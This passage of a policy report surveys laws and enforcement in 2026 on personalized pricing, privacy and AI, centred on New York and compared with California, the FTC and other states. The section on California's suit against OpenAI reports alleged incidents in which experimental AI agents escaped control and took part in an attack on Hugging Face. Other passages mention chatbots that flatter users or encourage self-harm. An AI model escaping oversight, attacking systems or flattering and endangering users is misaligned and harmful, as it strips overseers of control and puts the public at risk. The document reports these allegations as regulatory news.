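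New York then imposed a binding requirement. In January 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into personalized pricing without needing a new pricing law. He relied on the CCPA, which limits the use of personal data for purposes a company hasn't disclosed. A separate California statute, AB 325, took effect the same month, but it covers competitors that use a shared algorithm to coordinate prices, not companies that charge individuals according to their data.

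Other states overtook New York in 2026 by banning the practice in some markets.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Notice on personalized prices, in most industries | In force since November 10, 2025 |
| Maryland | Ban for food retailers | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Disclosure of certain personalized prices | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Ban for grocery retailers and delivery platforms | Signed July 23, 2026 |
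| New York | Ban in most industries (One Fair Price Act) | Passed June 4, 2026; no decision by the governor reported |
| New York City | Ban on using personal data to vary prices between customers | Approved by the City Council in November 2026 |

New Jersey also froze new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). These labels let a store change its shelf prices remotely. New York City was the second city to ban data-driven pricing, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

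New York and Tennessee also led a coalition of 16 state attorneys general that urged the FTC to write a separate rule on personalized pricing. The FTC had already raised the subject in April 2026, when it asked for public comment on possible new rules, including rules for food and grocery delivery platforms. In August it proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing across the economy, rather than the rule the states wanted. The coalition may have encouraged the FTC to go further, but the agency had begun its own work on the subject two years earlier.

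Genn and colleagues write that state attorneys general moved faster than federal regulators. Based on the record, much of the credit for that speed belongs to state legislatures, which passed the laws in the table.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC released the proposal on August 19, 2026, after a 2–0 vote. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency "does not have the legal authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances". It can, however, treat hidden personalization as an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5.

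The proposal applies where consumers reasonably expect that a price won't depend on their personal data. A business that personalizes such a price should clearly disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for the personalization, and the types of data involved. New York's notice discloses that the price is personalized but not the basis, and it identifies the data only as "personal". A retailer that displayed only New York's notice would probably fall short of the FTC's standard.

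The FTC says a business would probably disclose enough by telling a customer that the price reflects an estimate of what they are willing to pay, based on their earlier purchases through the same account. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC would also expect the business to verify that customers agreed to the use of their data for pricing, which New York's Act doesn't require.

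In one of the proposal's examples, a grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data shows that several children live in the household. New York's current Act allows this if the chain prints the eleven-word notice. The FTC would want the customer to know that the chain had used household data to estimate how much they would pay. Maryland and New Jersey have banned the practice for grocers.

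New York's law is stronger in other ways. It applies whether or not shoppers expect a uniform price, and the fixed wording it requires leaves companies little room to be vague. It is also binding, while the FTC's statement would bind neither companies nor the FTC itself. The statement would tell companies how the agency reads Section 5, but the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case.

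The FTC extended the comment period on the statement to September 25 and does not appear to have issued a final version. On October 28 it ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information about personalized pricing, so it is still gathering evidence on the practice.

### The One Fair Price Act

The proposed One Fair Price Act would replace New York's disclosure requirement for personalized pricing with a ban. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a business could not base a shopper's price on data about that shopper, such as purchases, browsing, location, income or apparent household size. Businesses could still use algorithms to respond to supply and demand, with a revised disclosure. The New York State Senate's text would also let companies calculate the cost of a trip or delivery, or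 assess local demand, using a location the customer has knowingly shared.

James's office was "instrumental in authoring the bill" and lobbied for it, according to *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026). Labor unions and AARP, which represents older Americans, campaigned alongside the office. The Technology Bureau's own role in the bill is unknown.

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 21 and the Assembly 100 to 42, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). Genn and colleagues date its passage to June 10, 2026, but that must be a mistake, because EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) announced the vote on June 4, and Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026) reported the next day that it had happened "last night".

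New York's law would not be the first of its kind. EPIC and Consumer Reports both placed the state third, after Maryland and Connecticut. Genn and colleagues describe Connecticut's law as a disclosure requirement, and by that account New York's ban was the second to pass a legislature. New Jersey's governor has since signed a ban while New York's bill was pending. New York could still have the first state ban that covers most of the economy, since Maryland's and New Jersey's apply to food.

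The main dispute is over discounts. *S.8623 May / A.9349 Torres*, a memo from the Business Council, the state's leading business lobby, argues that the bill would inadvertently prohibit personalized discounts, coupons and loyalty rewards. The Business Council launched a six-figure campaign against the bill in November 2026. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress also objected, calling the bill "a ban on savings", according to PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

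James's office disputes that reading. Its communications director, Alexis Richards, said staff had already met the Business Council to answer its questions, and that the group should bring any others to the office "instead of running to the press". The law firm Olshan (2026) also reads the bill as expressly allowing discounts, including coupons, loyalty programs and promotions for veterans and seniors. The Business Council's memo may describe an earlier draft, because it cites the bill by its original number, without the letter that marks the amended version. But the group was still making the argument in November, months after the final vote.

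A personalized discount can have the same effect as a personalized price. A store could list a shampoo at $12 for everyone and have an algorithm send $2 coupons only to customers who seem likely to shop elsewhere. Some people would then pay $10 and others $12, as if the store had set two prices. Stores can easily avoid the ban if the law allows every such coupon, but the Business Council is right if it allows none. The Senate's text excludes price changes based solely on "bona fide" discounts. A senior discount clearly qualifies, but the coupon is a harder case that a court might have to decide.

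Some supporters think the bill is too weak. Legislators removed a private right of action before passage, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), which asked Governor Kathy Hochul to restore it and reject exceptions for particular industries. Without that right, enforcement would depend on the Attorney General, as it does for the state's new ban on unfair practices.

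Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to decide on the One Fair Price Act, and was still considering it on November 19. No signature or veto has been reported. In the days after November 19, she finished acting on a batch of 61 other bills and negotiated later changes to at least five of them, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). She could make a similar deal here, signing the bill on condition that the legislature clarify the rules on discounts next year.

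If the governor signs the One Fair Price Act, a recent ruling could help retailers challenge it. On September 29, 2026, in *RealPage v. James*, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the part of a New York rent law that barred landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that coordinates prices among them. Caproni found that the recommendations were commercial speech and that the provision would probably fail the stricter First Amendment test, though she called it a "close call". *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) argues that the same reasoning could threaten laws that restrict pricing algorithms, including the One Fair Price Act.

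The ruling has little bearing on the existing disclosure law, which lets a store use any algorithm as long as it tells the customer. Even for the ban, the comparison is imperfect because RealPage sells recommendations to landlords, while a store that runs its own algorithm sets prices. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), another New York case, the Supreme Court distinguished laws that control what sellers may charge from laws that control how they describe their prices, and treated only the second kind as regulating speech. New York could argue that the One Fair Price Act is mainly a law about what stores charge. That argument would be weaker for any part of the Act that covered a software vendor's advice.

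## Privacy and AI: where other offices moved first

New York regulates stores that use personal data to set prices, but it still appears to have no general law on how companies collect, share and sell that data. A Senate committee approved the proposed New York Privacy Act in May 2025, but by January 2026 the bill was back in the committee where it started, according to FastDemocracy's *S 3044* (2025). LegiScan's *New York Legislature* lists the 2025–2026 session as adjourned, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

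Narrower bills have struggled too. New York Focus' *Lawmakers Take Another Crack at Protecting New Yorkers’ Health Data* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a health data bill and that legislators then introduced a version covering only data collected while a person is in New York. Empire Report's *The Missing Foundation* (2026), an opinion piece, calls the state's approach "whack-a-mole".

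New York has some specific privacy laws. The SHIELD Act of 2019 requires companies to take reasonable steps to secure private information, and the Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, limits what online services can collect from minors. For adults' data, though, the office has usually needed a false statement or a security failure to bring a case. In California, selling the data without letting people refuse is enough. New York's 2026 ban on unfair practices could narrow this gap, but the office does not appear to have used it in a privacy case yet.

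### Privacy settlements compared

| Enforcer | Company | Date | Sum | Main changes required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Disclose data sales; honor opt-out signals from browsers |
| California Attorney General | Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Apply an opt-out across a customer's linked streaming services |
| CalPrivacy | Honda | March 2025 | $632,500 | Simplify opt-outs; sign privacy contracts with advertising companies |
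| CalPrivacy | Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Fix opt-outs; have an executive certify compliance for four years |
| Texas Attorney General | Meta | July 2024 | $1.4 billion | Notify the state of plans that may involve biometric data |
| Texas Attorney General | Google | May 2025 | $1.375 billion | No new product changes, according to Google |
| New York Attorney General | Eight car insurers | October 2025 | $14.2 million | Strengthen security programs and monitoring |
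| New York, California and Connecticut | Illuminate Education | November 2025 | $5.1 million | Strengthen protection of student data |

The Sephora case was the California Attorney General's first public settlement under the CCPA. Sephora let other companies track visitors to its website in return for advertising and analytics services. California treated that exchange as a sale of data, even though no cash changed hands. Sephora told customers that it did not sell their data, and it ignored Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends each website a request not to sell the visitor's information. A later settlement with Disney was the largest under the CCPA at the time.

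CalPrivacy's early cases were about whether opt-outs worked. Honda asked people for eight pieces of information before it would stop selling their data, and its cookie tool required more steps to refuse tracking than to accept it. Tractor Supply's opt-out form didn't stop the trackers on its website. Neither company's practices would necessarily have been deceptive under New York's older law.

Texas collected far more because its 2009 biometric law carries much higher penalties. The state accused Facebook of capturing the facial geometry of people in uploaded photographs without their consent. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, 56,000 violations would total $1.4 billion, and Facebook had millions of users in Texas. The Google settlement covered location tracking and private browsing as well as biometrics. In 2022, a coalition of 40 states had obtained $391.5 million from Google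 over location tracking.

The New York insurance cases were about data security. Attackers typed basic details into the insurers' online quote tools, which automatically filled in other information, including driver's license numbers. The breaches affected more than 825,000 New Yorkers. Gibson Dunn noted that the office's 2025 breach settlements consistently required risk assessments, encryption and staff training. These terms make data theft less likely, but they do little to limit what a company may do with data it holds securely.

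### California's rules on automated decisions

CalPrivacy can also write general privacy rules, which New York's bureau cannot. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on January 1, 2026, and companies that already use the technology must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules cover software that uses personal data to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. A company that uses it must:

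1. tell people beforehand what the software is for and how it works;
2. let them opt out, unless an exception applies, such as an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision;
3. explain on request how the software reached its result in their case.

If a landlord's software scores rental applicants and rejects everyone below a cutoff, the rules apply. They would not apply if a manager understood the score, weighed it with other information and had the authority to overrule it. They would still apply if the manager simply approved every recommendation.

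Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess the risks of certain data uses that began before the rules took effect, and the largest must complete their first cybersecurity audits by April 2028. New York can sue a landlord or lender over an unlawful automated decision, but the bureau cannot require all landlords and lenders to explain their automated decisions in advance.

### AI cases under older laws

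States and the FTC have mostly brought their AI cases under consumer protection laws much like New York's.

Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, in September 2024. Pieces sold hospitals a program that summarized patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model generates as if it were true. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it violated the state's deceptive practices law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. The settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises and to warn customers about known risks. The case shows that a state can challenge a technical claim without an AI statute, though no court tested the theory.

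Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest in July 2025. Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The state relied on its consumer protection law and on federal and state fair lending law. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to test its models for unfair outcomes and report to the state.

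The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Another was against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC argued that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive shoppers, much as it had argued against Devumi, which sold social media followers. The FTC's order barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service but imposed no fine.

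In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set that order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Posting fake reviews remained illegal under the FTC's 2024 rule, but the agency had become less willing to hold the maker of a general writing tool responsible for what its users might do.

### California's suit against OpenAI

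California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a much larger case against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. It concerns an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing.

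The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its controls. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

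California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. The nuisance claim is less familiar in this setting because under it, unsafe testing counts as a harm to the public even when the people at risk have never used the company's products.

The state wants a court to order safer practices, restitution and the surrender of profits. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000. The orders and any surrender of profits could matter more than the penalty, unless the court counts violations by the number of people misled.

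OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That response doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls, though it may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant.

### New York's AI investigations

New York began investigating OpenAI before California announced its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. On June 12, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James's office sent the company a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena covered records on advertising, user engagement, health data and the treatment of minors and seniors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). It also covered sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they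 want to hear, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). New York and Colorado were among the states leading the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

Other states went to court first. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. Eight more states followed with separate suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages self-harm, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Some of the suits also seek to restrict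 the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

New York does not appear to have sued or settled with any developer over the behavior of an AI model. In October it joined other states in asking a bankruptcy court to protect users of Character.AI, a chatbot company. The states want any sale to carry privacy and child-safety conditions because a buyer could acquire millions of private conversations and voice recordings, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). New York has also continued to litigate against TikTok over features that it says are addictive to young people.

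A joint investigation can take longer than a single state's suit but produce more. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved nearly every state's claims over young people's use of social media, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The OpenAI inquiry could still lead to a large case, but for now New York is only investigating, while at least ten other states have sued.

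### Frontier AI: the RAISE Act and SB 53

New York has done more through legislation. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. It targets severe risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or committing crimes automatically, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

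New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), but California's governor signed first. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes that brought RAISE closer to California's law. CIO Dive quoted her as saying that New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework". Both laws require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

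| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
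| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for later ones |

New York splits the work between two agencies. The Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, writes the rules, charges developers fees and publishes an annual report, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the department's new technology office has opened registration for large developers, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to make a required report, makes a false statement or doesn't follow its own published safety plan. The Attorney General's new AI unit, rather than the Technology Bureau, will lead that work.

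New York's faster deadline and dedicated regulator are advantages over California's law, but they are untested because no duties under RAISE have begun. California's frontier AI law has been in force for a year, yet the heading of the state's complaint against OpenAI cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. LexBlog reports that Illinois's legislature had passed a frontier AI bill by June 2026.

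### Chatbots and accuracy warnings

New York was early in regulating AI companions, chatbots designed to simulate a continuing relationship. Its first law on them took effect in November 2025, about two months before California's. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a person, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

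On October 28, 2026, Hochul signed a stricter law for users under 18. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features, including pretending to be human, encouraging secrecy and engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Companies must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterward, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

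New York's law to protect children from AI chatbots lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 and creates a public website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a court could also order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data.

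Levy and LaCasse write that the duties begin on January 1, 2027, but *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, which summarizes a later announcement by the Attorney General's office, gives June 2027.

The law's wording may also cause trouble. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. A chatbot that claims to love a 14-year-old is easy to classify, but one that writes "I'm sorry you had a bad day" is harder because the law also bans suggestions that a chatbot has emotions. In September 2026, California instead required developers to assess risks to children each year and submit to independent audits.

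Hochul was less willing to regulate chatbots for everyone. On November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Hochul objected that it would cover artistic work that isn't meant to be factual and might violate free-speech protections, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Clyde Vanel, hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027. ChatGPT already displays such a warning, so the veto mainly affects companies that put the warning in their terms of service or don't give one.

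### The fight over federal preemption

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defense bill, and Congress left the provision out.

President Donald Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened some states' federal broadband money and asked for a proposal that Congress could enact. It does not directly stop states from enforcing their AI laws, though Fox-Sowell describes it as a ban on enforcement.

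The order directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI, including when that section's ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. Under this theory, a state that made a developer change an accurate answer would be forcing the developer to deceive its customers.

That theory fits RAISE and SB 53 poorly, since both mainly require disclosures and reports. A First Amendment challenge to those disclosures would be more plausible. An FTC policy statement also can't override a state law by itself, because a court would have to find a conflict. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers but would not become a general AI regulator unless Congress told it to (VanDruff and Cahill, *FTC Oversight Hearing*, 2026).

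Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company can't easily build one model to satisfy 50 sets of requirements, and that small companies would suffer most. AI services cross state lines, so one large state's rules can shape products everywhere. The argument is strongest where state laws set conflicting technical requirements, and weaker for New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, because New York deliberately moved its law closer to California's.

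The attorneys general replied that AI poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states need their existing laws and the freedom to write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Federal inaction supports their case, because if Congress displaced state laws without replacing them, fewer protections would remain. In his order, Trump partly accepted the point about children by exempting child-safety laws from the preemption he asked Congress to enact. New York's chatbot law for minors is therefore probably safer from preemption than RAISE.

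Congress has not settled the dispute. In June 2026, state lawmakers opposed the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would preempt state AI laws and authorize $100 million a year for a federal AI standards center. By December 4, 2026, the three leading bills to regulate frontier AI were newer proposals that would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had passed, so RAISE remained on course to take effect on January 1.
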